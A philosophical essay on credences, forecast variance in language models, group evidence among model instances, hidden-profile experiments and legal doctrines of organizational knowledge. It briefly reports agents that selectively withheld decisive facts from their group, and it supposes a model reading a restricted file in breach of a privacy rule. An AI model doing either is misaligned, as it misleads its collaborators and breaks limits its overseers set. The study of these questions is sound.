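Another reply is that the agent should bet as if the probability were the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. It would then take both bets. But it would also have to treat a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too unspecific to determine a probability, it would be strange for it to determine a price to the penny.

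The range might instead narrow when the agent acts. An agent that refused the bet against rain would then have a range from 0.6 to 0.8 and would take the bet on rain. Elga objects that, on this view, people who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

A better reply applies the rule to whole plans. Refusing both bets is not the best plan at any probability, so Levi's rule excludes it. Elga responds with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused the first bet, which is against rain, her choice about the second has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her the first. It is hard to see why she should be free to refuse the second bet in one situation but not in the other. Some philosophers answer that rational agents stick to their plans because agents who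 do so fare better overall. Elga finds it mysterious that breaking a plan should matter to someone who doesn't mind breaking it.

An agent that follows maximin does better if it looks ahead. If it takes the bet against rain, it will take the other bet too, because doing so raises its lowest expected value from −5 to 5. If it refuses the bet against rain, it will also refuse the other and end up with nothing. An agent that foresees this takes both bets. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not shown that good sequences of choices require precise credences. Elga grants that some versions of maximin can be read as advice for agents that are not perfectly rational, and that the argument is not an objection to them when they are read that way.

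The objection has little force against a single choice between drugs, but it matters for a system that makes thousands of choices. The simplest safeguard is for the system to pick one reasonable probability within the range and use it every time. Elga can accept this, since agents can be required to have precise credences without everyone with the same evidence having to have the same one. So the agent's own credence seems the best guide, provided the agent has a stable one.

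### How much language models' estimates vary

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models how likely each of 675 large cancer trials was to run to completion. In six identical runs on 150 of the trials, the typical standard deviation of a forecast was about 2 percentage points. That is as large as the range from 0.97 to 0.99, so variation of this size could change which drug a patient gets. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, jumped between 0 and 100 percent on about a fifth of the trials. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and these were more stable, with about 96 percent of the variance between responses and 4 percent between repeated forecasts.

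Much of the variation between runs can come from the reasoning before an answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variance in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

A model can also give the same answer every time and still be sensitive to wording. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's return on various stocks. It gave identical answers in all five runs 95 percent of the time, but its answers to related questions were often inconsistent. In one case, it assigned probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two non-overlapping ranges, but 0.82 to the two ranges combined. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question, such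 as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the answers less coherent. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models chose differently when the same decision was framed in equivalent ways, but the strongest model they tested largely did not.

Different models can disagree widely about the same evidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports large differences between models that received identical news and market data, including two from the same Llama 4 family. But forecasts can also differ because the models had different evidence, and this can be mistaken for a difference in judgment. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for open forecasting questions, so they could later give different models the same results. Changing the search service affected accuracy more than changing the model did.

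### What averaging improves

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such forecasts with the Brier score, which averages the squared error of the credences over many questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten runs of a forecasting system reduced its score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. On another set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search reduced the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Errors in which the probabilities of a claim and its denial did not add up to 1 also fell by 76 percent.

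Some improvement is a mathematical certainty. For *n* forecasts pᵢ with average p̄, and an outcome *o* of 1 or 0,

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average penalty of the separate forecasts, and the right side is the penalty of the average forecast, plus the variance of the forecasts. Averaging therefore gives a lower penalty than choosing a forecast at random, on average by exactly the variance, whichever way the event turns out. The gains in these two studies correspond to typical spreads of roughly 7 and 10 percentage points.

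The formula doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best forecaster. In Fezzi's study, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the higher probability to the finished trial in 90 percent of pairs of one finished trial and one that stopped early, compared with 86 percent for the average of the four models. Averaging also can't remove an error that every run shares, which is why it made GPT-OSS-120B's answers only modestly more coherent. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervising model that identified disagreements between runs and searched for evidence to settle them improved the score further, to 0.1125. At least some of the disagreements apparently concerned facts that the system could look up.

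### Noise or different standards

The formula for the benefit of averaging applies to any spread of forecasts, including one between two people who reason perfectly well from different priors, so the benefit doesn't show whether the variation was noise or reasonable disagreement.

Variation between identical runs is probably noise in most cases, since an agent with one set of standards should reach one answer. If a system's runs scatter between 0.97 and 0.99, the scatter alone doesn't show that giving either drug is permissible. If the system has time, it should average several runs and act on the result. At an average of 0.98, A is worth 78, so the system should give B.

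Lasting differences between models are more likely to reflect different standards. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) examines questions with no uniquely correct answer. The identity of the model explained 47 percent of the variance in how much it disagreed with the others, while the case explained 20 percent. This suggests that the models have stable tendencies, but a stable tendency can be a bias. To count as a reasonable standard, it should also produce probabilities that are consistent with one another, guide the model's choices and are about as accurate as those produced by rival standards. Smolin and Wilder's method tests some of these requirements by checking whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts its other answers and decisions. For the most capable models, it predicted them well.

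Another test is to give the systems the same new evidence. Suppose one system estimates 0.990 from the small enzyme study because its λ is 0, and another estimates 0.971 because its λ is 4. They then learn of 100 more people with the condition, all of whom have the first form. By Carnap's rule, their estimates should rise to 0.995 and 0.985. If repeated trials match such predictions, the systems probably have different standards, but if the gap between their estimates changes unpredictably, it was probably noise.

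In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on nine open models. They gave the models evidence about a coin and then added new tosses to calculate how many new tosses the earlier evidence counted for. For an ideal reasoner, 64 earlier tosses count as much as 64 new ones. For these models, they counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when the context listed every toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. A model whose estimate depends this much on presentation isn't applying one consistent standard. When the models first wrote the totals into the context themselves, the 64 tosses counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in either format. So a system that has to choose between A and B should write down the study's numbers before it estimates the probability, and researchers should have it do so before they attribute its disagreement with another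 system to different standards.

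## Whether copies of a model share one body of evidence

Two running copies of a model can reach different estimates because they have read different things. In the last version of the AI drug case, a second instance has the patient's test result in its context, but the instance that must choose the drug does not. A fact stored in their shared weights can be evidence for either instance, provided that instance would recall it in its own context. But what one instance reads doesn't change those weights, so the test result isn't part of the evidence of the instance choosing the drug.

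It is harder to say what evidence the instances have together. If a clinic runs fifty of them as a single system, what the system ought to do depends on what counts as a group's evidence.

### Four accounts of a group's evidence

Philosophers have written more about what groups believe and know than about their evidence. But if evidence is knowledge, as Williamson holds, an account of group knowledge is also an account of group evidence. In *Group belief for a reason*, Brown (2022) distinguishes summative accounts, on which a group's beliefs are a function of its members' beliefs, from non-summative ones. The simplest summative account of evidence adds up what the members have:

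*Sum: a group's evidence includes everything that any member has as evidence.*

A stricter account requires enough of the members to have it:

*Share: a group has a fact as evidence when a significant number of its operative members do.*

Operative members are those with the authority to decide for the group. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) discusses a condition of this form for group knowledge. The term "significant number" is deliberately vague, because one member with executive power is sometimes enough.

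Margaret Gilbert imagined a group whose members all believe the same thing but keep quiet for fear of ridicule. It seems wrong to say that the group believes it. On Gilbert's view, a group believes what its members jointly accept, whatever they think in private, which suggests this account of evidence:

*Joint acceptance: a group has a fact as evidence when its members have openly accepted it together.*

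Other non-summative accounts depend on how the group works:

*Joint use: a group has a fact as evidence when its organization lets the fact guide what the group concludes and does.*

According to Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove (2024), in *Group Evidence, Group Belief, and Group Responsibility Transmission*, Brown counts as a group's evidence the facts to which the group itself has a respectable relation, such as knowledge or justified belief. Simion and her co-authors instead count facts that groups of that type have the capacity to take in. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (2022) lets the organization include devices that store or process information, which suits a system made of software.

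*Who Knows?*, an essay by Kallestrup, describes two cases that distinguish these accounts. In the first, from Frederick Schmitt, a driver is on trial for careless driving. Every juror has heard from a reliable source that the driver caused the accident, but the judge tells them to ignore this hearsay, and the evidence presented in court is too weak to convict. The jury therefore doesn't know that the driver caused the accident, although each juror does. In the second, a physicist confirms a theory and a mathematician proves that parallel universes exist if the theory is true, but they never discuss their work. An assistant who understands neither result combines them in a paper. The team now knows that parallel universes exist, although none of its members does.

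| Account | Is the hearsay the jury's evidence? | Are both results the team's evidence? | Is a test result that one of fifty instances has read the system's evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share | Yes | Unclear, since only one member has each | No, unless that instance decides for the system |
| Joint acceptance | No | No, since the members never discuss them | No, until the instances accept it together |
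| Joint use | No, since the rules keep it out of the verdict | Yes, since the assistant combines them | Only if the system can use it in making the choice |

Joint use gives the most plausible answers. Joint acceptance seems too strict, because a group could keep a warning out of its evidence by never discussing it. Simion and colleagues describe a company in which two of the four founders know that its product is poisoning the local water and the other two have no way of knowing. The company is to blame, although the founders never jointly accepted that anything was wrong.

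### Lackey's museum guards

Jennifer Lackey combines the first two accounts. Brown (2023) explains in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* that, for Lackey, a group justifiably believes a claim only if a significant proportion of its operative members justifiably believe it, on grounds that are consistent when combined. All the evidence that the members have, or should have had, must also support the claim.

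Lackey developed this account from cases about museum guards. Suppose that 60 of 100 guards believe a colleague is planning to steal a painting. Twenty have a clue that points to Albert, twenty to Bernard and twenty to Cecil, and everyone knows that a thief would work alone. Most of the guards justifiably expect a theft, but their grounds contradict one another, so by Lackey's conditions the group's belief is not justified.

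Brown questions Lackey's judgement about the guards, and a calculation supports Brown's doubt. Suppose each suspect initially has a 1 percent chance of being the thief, with a 97 percent chance that there is no thief. Each clue is 1,000 times as likely if its suspect is guilty as if he isn't. One clue alone makes an inside theft about 91 percent likely. All three together make it 97 percent likely, although they give little indication of who the thief is. So the museum ought to lock up its paintings but not dismiss Albert. The conflict between the clues matters if it casts doubt on them, since at least two must be misleading. Either way, one has to combine the guards' evidence rather than count the guards who expect a theft.

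### What the instances know between them

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a precise version of the sum account. Let *w* be the actual situation and Rᵢ(w) the set of situations compatible with agent *i*'s information. Agent *i* knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation in that set.

*Distributed knowledge: a group G has distributed knowledge of p in w just when p is true in every situation in ⋂ᵢ∈G Rᵢ(w), the set of situations that every member's information leaves open.*

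In other words, *p* follows from the members' combined knowledge. Suppose that in the drug case a gene, rather than the enzyme, determines whether A or C is the cure, and that carriers and non-carriers react in opposite ways. Instance 1 has read that the patient carries the gene, and Instance 2 has read that drug C kills carriers.

| Is the patient a carrier? | Which drug kills carriers? | Cure | Open for instance 1? | Open for instance 2? |
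|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | C | A | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | A | C | Yes | No |
| No | C | C | No | Yes |
| No | A | A | No | No |

Each instance's information is consistent with two situations, one in which A is the cure and one in which C is. If these are equally likely, each instance should give A a 0.5 probability of being the cure and prefer drug B, which is worth 80. Only the first row is consistent with both instances' information, so they have distributed knowledge that A is the cure. If they combine their facts, A is worth 100.

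This doesn't mean that either instance ought to give A. If they can't communicate, Kiesewetter's objection to counting what an unreachable person knows applies to them too. Distributed knowledge also includes everything that follows from the combined facts, however long it would take to work out.

If instance 1 can ask, Kiesewetter's rule for later actions applies. An answer would raise the value of its best option from 80 to 100, so asking is worth up to 20 points, minus any loss from the delay.

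### What the instances have to tell each other

It would not help for the two instances to exchange their probabilities. Each would report 0.5, and would have reported 0.5 whatever it had read. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a similar example, in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one the company delivered. They measure what is lost when agents report exact probabilities instead of facts:

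Δ = H(Y | P) − H(Y | U)

Here *Y* is the right answer, *P* is the reported probabilities, and *U* is everything the agents have observed. H measures the uncertainty that remains, also given what the agents know in common. In the gene case, Δ is 1 bit, which is all the information there was to share. In a test with connectors and other specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When software passed on the specifications themselves, a model got all 60 right.

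Probabilities are enough when the agents' observations are independent given the answer. Suppose that each instance has the result of a separate, independent test that is 90 percent accurate, and both favour A. Alone, each ought to give B. Together the results make the probability that A is the cure

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.988

which is above the threshold of about 0.982 for giving A. But if both instances have read the *same* test report, the probability is still 0.9, and B is still the right choice. An instance that receives only "0.9" can't tell which situation it is in, so instances should pass on their facts along with the sources. This fits the argument in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that a group's attitudes should depend on the group's evidence and not on its members' attitudes.

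The sender also has to know which facts to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code and another had the manual. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents got 74 of 100 answers right when the second agent sent entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the first agent asked about its code. A more compact format removed the advantage of asking when the manual was small. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the compact message delivered all of them, but the receiving model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until the researchers gave it more time to think.

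### Hidden-profile experiments

Psychologists had studied the same problem in people. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. They gave each member only part of the information, and the part that all members shared counted against the best candidate. In this arrangement, called a hidden profile, the best choice becomes clear only when members share what each alone knows. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarize the later research. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups with a hidden profile are less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all start with every fact.

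*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that apply this design to groups of language models. In one task, four agents choose between a town across a bridge, a town through a tunnel and a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The hill is the right choice, but every agent has read that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. As in the gene case, the private facts matter mainly in combination.

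The table shows how often group members chose correctly. The first two rows cover three initial tasks, and the others cover all of HiddenBench. The last row comes from Babu and colleagues, who tested newer models.

| Group members | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models from 2025 | 8–22% | 30.1% (average) | 80.7% (average) |
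| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.8% | 47.4% | 93.3% |

Most of the loss in these tasks came from facts that nobody mentioned. When Li and colleagues made each agent's first message include all the information it had, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. Instructing agents to share everything helped much less, at least on the three initial tasks, where accuracy reached 46.7 percent. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

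Better procedures can make up for much of this. Babu and colleagues added a controller that decides which agent speaks next and whether to ask it to supply new facts or challenge the leading answer. The best version averaged 83 percent across 12 models, compared with 26 percent when agents took turns. But the controller uses more computation because it tries out possible next steps before keeping one.

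A more capable model doesn't necessarily share more. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told their group with what they answered in private. In their mathematical model, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if the rate at which dissenting agents state the majority's answer is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

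where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing disagreement and *a* is the rate at which agents that go along with the majority also adopt its answer in private. If γ is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, for example, the limit is 40 percent. Models that reason before answering tended to share facts that supported their own choice and keep back facts that pointed to the right one. The older GPT-4o-mini brought the decisive facts into the discussion more often and gained more from it, although it used them less well.

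In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents that all ran the same model, and found that the agents' main difficulty was using the facts. The tasks ranged from finding the largest number to sorting a whole list. The three models they tested had average success rates of 36.9, 16.9 and 8.2 percent. On the simplest tasks, the best model scored 88 percent for partly correct work but succeeded only 62 percent of the time, which suggests that its agents often had most of the information but failed to combine it, even though their weights were identical.

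### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

An instance supplies new evidence when it reports a test result that another hasn't seen, but much less when it merely agrees with the other's conclusion from the same data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if agents have no relevant information beyond what they all share, discussion between them can't add information about the answer. Discussion could still help by giving the agents more time to think, but simpler methods may help more. Across 14 combinations of models and tests from an earlier study, single answers were right 67.0 percent of the time, debates among five agents 71.5 percent, and majority votes among five separate answers 74.7 percent.

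Like averaging, voting can't remove errors that the voters share, and even different models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

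Copies of one model should have even more errors in common, since they have the same training and blind spots. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS 20B checks altered mathematical work. On one measure, taking a majority vote among the model's own answers reduced its score from 76.3 to 32.0 percent, because the vote made a common mistake more consistent. Giving copies separate contexts should remove some shared errors, such as those from reading the same misleading draft, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) leaves open whether this is enough without also using different models.

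*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* correlated voters is worth, where γ is now the correlation between them:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Shared errors change what the system ought to do in the long-calculation version of the drug case. In that version, two independent runs, each right 95 percent of the time, justified giving A if both favoured it. Suppose instead that in 4 percent of cases every copy makes the same mistake, and in the rest each copy errs independently about 1 percent of the time. Each copy is still right about 95 percent of the time, but a majority of a thousand copies is right only 96 percent of the time. If the majority favours A, the probability that A is the cure is therefore 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.01, or about 0.951, and the system ought to give B however many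 copies it consults. A majority for A would justify giving A only if the rate of shared mistakes were below about 0.8 percent.

Models can also mistake repetition for support. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on notes from a group discussion, with tags showing which agents had each fact. The model gave more weight to facts that many agents had, even though those agents had all been given the same fact by the researchers. Removing or shuffling the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in the tasks arranged like a classic hidden profile.

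### When a system is one holder of evidence

The joint-use account suggests treating many instances as one holder of evidence when they meet three conditions. First, what one instance reads should reach whichever instance makes the choice, in time and in the ordinary course of considering it, much as Otto's notebook supplies an address when he thinks about where to go. Second, the system should pass on facts with their sources, so that it doesn't count one report several times. Third, it should use the facts about as well as a single instance would with all of them in its context. Shared weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since different models could form such a system and fifty unconnected copies could not.

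In the gene case, suppose that instance 1 must choose the drug.

| Connection between the instances | Drug instance 1 ought to give if it must act now | Drug it ought to give if it has an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| They exchange only probabilities | B | B |
| Instance 1 can ask, and has good reason to | B | A, after asking |
| Software has already copied the relevant facts into instance 1's context | A | A |

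The system already has both facts as evidence for this choice only in the last row. Researchers can use hidden-profile tasks to test whether a real system is like this, by comparing the group with a single instance that has every fact. By this test, the groups of GPT-4.1 agents that talked freely were not one holder of evidence, but the groups whose agents had to disclose everything at the start came close. A system can also pass for some kinds of information and fail for others, for example if it copies laboratory results to every instance but not free-text notes.

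Some barriers between instances are deliberate. A hospital may bar the instance treating one patient from reading another patient's file, just as a court bars a jury from using hearsay. The file is then not part of the system's evidence about the first patient's treatment, even if another instance has read it. The law may still count the hospital as knowing what the file contains.

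## What the organization deploying the systems counts as knowing

A hospital that bars an instance from opening a patient's file still holds the file, and a court may have to decide whether the hospital knew what was in it. Courts have faced similar questions for decades, first about employees and more recently about software. They have had to decide whether an organization knows only what someone there has read, or also what its records contain and what it could have learned by combining them. They decide these questions to determine who is liable, which is a narrower matter than what an organization ought to do.

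### The sum of what a bank's employees knew

US law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller two to four cheques, each for less than that amount. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

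In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), prosecutors charged a bank with failing to report certain withdrawals. The offence required wilfulness, so they had to show that the bank knew it should report them. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" from their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and shouldn't escape responsibility because no single employee knew everything relevant.

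This collective knowledge doctrine resembles the view that a group's evidence is the sum of its members' evidence. The doctrine doesn't cover records that no employee has read. To conclude that the bank had acted wilfully, the jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

The case is weaker support for adding together what different employees knew than its language suggests, because the court could have reached the same result from what individual employees knew. According to the First Circuit, two head tellers knew both how the customer withdrew his money and that the bank had to report large withdrawals, though the jury acquitted them of aiding the offence. The bank had also sent a memo to all its head tellers and branch managers saying that several transactions in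 a day could count together.

### When separate facts do not add up to knowledge

A later case tested the doctrine on facts where combining employees' knowledge could have changed the outcome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to advise it on rules for recycling radioactive materials. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies involved in recycling such materials. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found against SAIC, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

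In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict on the false claims and ordered a new trial. The jury instruction had allowed jurors to find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the company's other work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts of interest. The False Claims Act defines knowledge as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The court held that innocent facts scattered among people who may never have spoken to one another do not meet that definition.

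A company still can't protect itself just by keeping its employees apart. The D.C. Circuit said that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff may be able to use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The ruling interprets one statute, and the court distinguished the Boston decision instead of rejecting it. But the court had already expressed doubts, in cases under other laws, about combining employees' states of mind.

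The SAIC ruling is the better guide to what an organization has as evidence. A fact that follows only from combining what two people who don't know each other know can't guide anyone's choice until someone combines it. The organization can still be at fault for not trying to do so, just as a lawyer can break Rule 11 by not checking a citation. However, the False Claims Act excuses ordinary negligence, so a company may check less than it should without being liable under the Act.

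### Trades that nobody saw

When software makes the decisions, there may be no employee who knows about them at the time. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program that took prices from other exchanges to place most of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to this program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Because few orders remained by 19 April, the exchange's software treated two traders as unable to repay the ether they had borrowed and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

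That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program based its offers on the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04, in case there were too few orders. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,090 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

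In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. That defence depended partly on whether B2C2 knew, or should have known, about the mistake. The majority held that when a program always gives the same output for the same input, the court should look at the programmer's knowledge, from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The test was whether he had set the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and had meant to take advantage of that. The court found that he hadn't. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he didn't learn of the exchange's problems until after the trades. The majority also thought that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would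 work, not about the terms of the contracts.

Lord Mance, who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. When B2C2's programmer saw them the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought the programmer must have realized almost immediately that the market price had not really changed, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges.

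B2C2 could have compared its offers with the prices on those exchanges, but the part of its program that produced the starting price used only Quoine's orders. Under the majority's test, the other prices mattered only if they affected what the programmer knew or should have known before the trades. Lord Mance takes them into account by imagining a trader who looks at them. This is a sensible way to decide whether B2C2 should keep its gain once the error has been discovered, but it is less useful for judging what the program should have done at the time, because the imagined trader has facts that the program lacked.

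The majority's test would be hard to apply to a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. The developer trains the model, while the company deploying it writes its instructions and chooses what data it can use. Neither has set the model's response to each situation the way B2C2's programmer set the fallback price. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that might have "a mind of [their] own".

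### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting, says the company's safety team flagged her after conversations about gun violence, but the company did not alert the police. According to The Yeshiva World's *OPENAI SUED*, the province alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had identified disturbing activity on the account.

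What happened next is more disputed. The province says in its lawsuit that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny notes that this claim rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that other suits attribute the decision to OpenAI's global affairs team, and that OpenAI denies the claims.

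Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed suits in federal court in California on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI asked a California court to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province sued on 21 September.

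On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company denied having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The allegations had not yet gone to trial.

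If members of the safety team read the flagged conversations and recommended calling the police, nobody had to combine scattered facts, and those conversations were part of the company's evidence on almost any account. Whether they showed that she was planning an attack, as the survivors allege, depends on what the conversations contained and what else the company knew in 2025, not on what happened in February. Whether the law required a warning is a separate question, since an organization can have strong evidence of a danger without a legal duty to report it.

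The company also held conversations that staff may not have read. The dispute is partly about whether updates to ChatGPT in the fall of 2025, after the flag, made it easier for her to get violent content, which OpenAI denies. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. When a model refuses one request, its context may not include the others. The company's records can show the whole pattern, but a person or program has to look for it before it can guide a decision.

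### One patient under the courts' standards

The legal standards lead to different conclusions in the gene version of the drug case, in which carriers and non-carriers react in opposite ways to drugs A and C. Suppose a nurse has read that the patient carries the gene, and a pharmacist knows that drug C kills carriers. Together these facts show that A is the cure, but the nurse and pharmacist never speak, and the model choosing the drug has neither fact. The table applies each standard to this case and to a simpler one, in which an unread test result in the hospital's database shows that A is the cure.

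| Standard | Does the hospital know what the nurse's and pharmacist's facts imply? | Does it know the unread test result? |
|---|---|---|
| Jury instruction in *Bank of New England* | Yes | No |
| SAIC ruling | No, unless it deliberately or recklessly avoided connecting them | No, unless it deliberately or recklessly avoided reading it |
| *Quoine* majority | No, unless whoever set up the software knew or should have known | No, unless whoever set up the software knew or should have known |
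| Lord Mance | Yes, if a reasonable doctor who saw the case would realize it at once | Yes, if a reasonable doctor who saw the case would have the result |

These answers extend rules about reporting, fraud and contracts to a medical choice, so they are only analogies. None of them changes what the model ought to do if it must act immediately. It can't respond to facts that haven't reached it, so it ought to give the safe drug B even if the hospital counts as knowing that A is the cure.

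### Who should connect the records

A deployed model can act on the organization's evidence only to the extent that the organization makes it available to the model. The people who design the system decide what information the software puts in the model's context and what the model can look up, and they can have reasons that the model lacks for connecting records.

Suppose that for one prescription in every hundred, another department holds a fact that would let the model prescribe a cure worth 100 points instead of drug B, which is worth 80. The model can't tell which patients these are. Checking with that department about any one patient has an expected gain of 0.2 points, so the model shouldn't check if the delay loses 0.5 points. But if software could copy the relevant facts into the model's context at a loss of 0.05 points per prescription, the hospital would gain a net average of 0.15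 points on each, or 1,500 points over 10,000 prescriptions. The hospital should build that connection, even though checking isn't worthwhile for any single prescription.

For the same reason, an instance's narrow context doesn't excuse the organization. A company could keep inconvenient facts out of every decision by giving each instance as little information as possible. Each instance might then act as it should on the evidence it has, but the company would have deliberately avoided learning the truth, like a contractor whose structure keeps it ignorant.

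Many barriers have better purposes, such as protecting patients' privacy or stopping a bank's traders from seeing what its lenders learn in confidence. Suppose a model is technically able to open a restricted file, but a privacy rule gives it decisive reason not to. Under Kiesewetter's constraint for later actions, the file's contents then give the model no reason to choose one drug over another, because it would not learn them if it acted as it should.

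If the model breaks the rule and reads the file, it has the fact. A rule that only restricts access doesn't require the model to ignore what it has learned, and it would be hard to justify giving a patient a worse drug to make up for the breach. Other rules also restrict use, like the one that requires jurors to disregard hearsay they have heard. The organization can enforce such a rule more reliably by keeping the information out of the model's context than by telling the model to ignore it.

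A privacy rule may also allow exceptions in emergencies. If the model has good reason to think a restricted file contains a fact that could save its patient, and there is time, it should ask someone with the authority to open the file.
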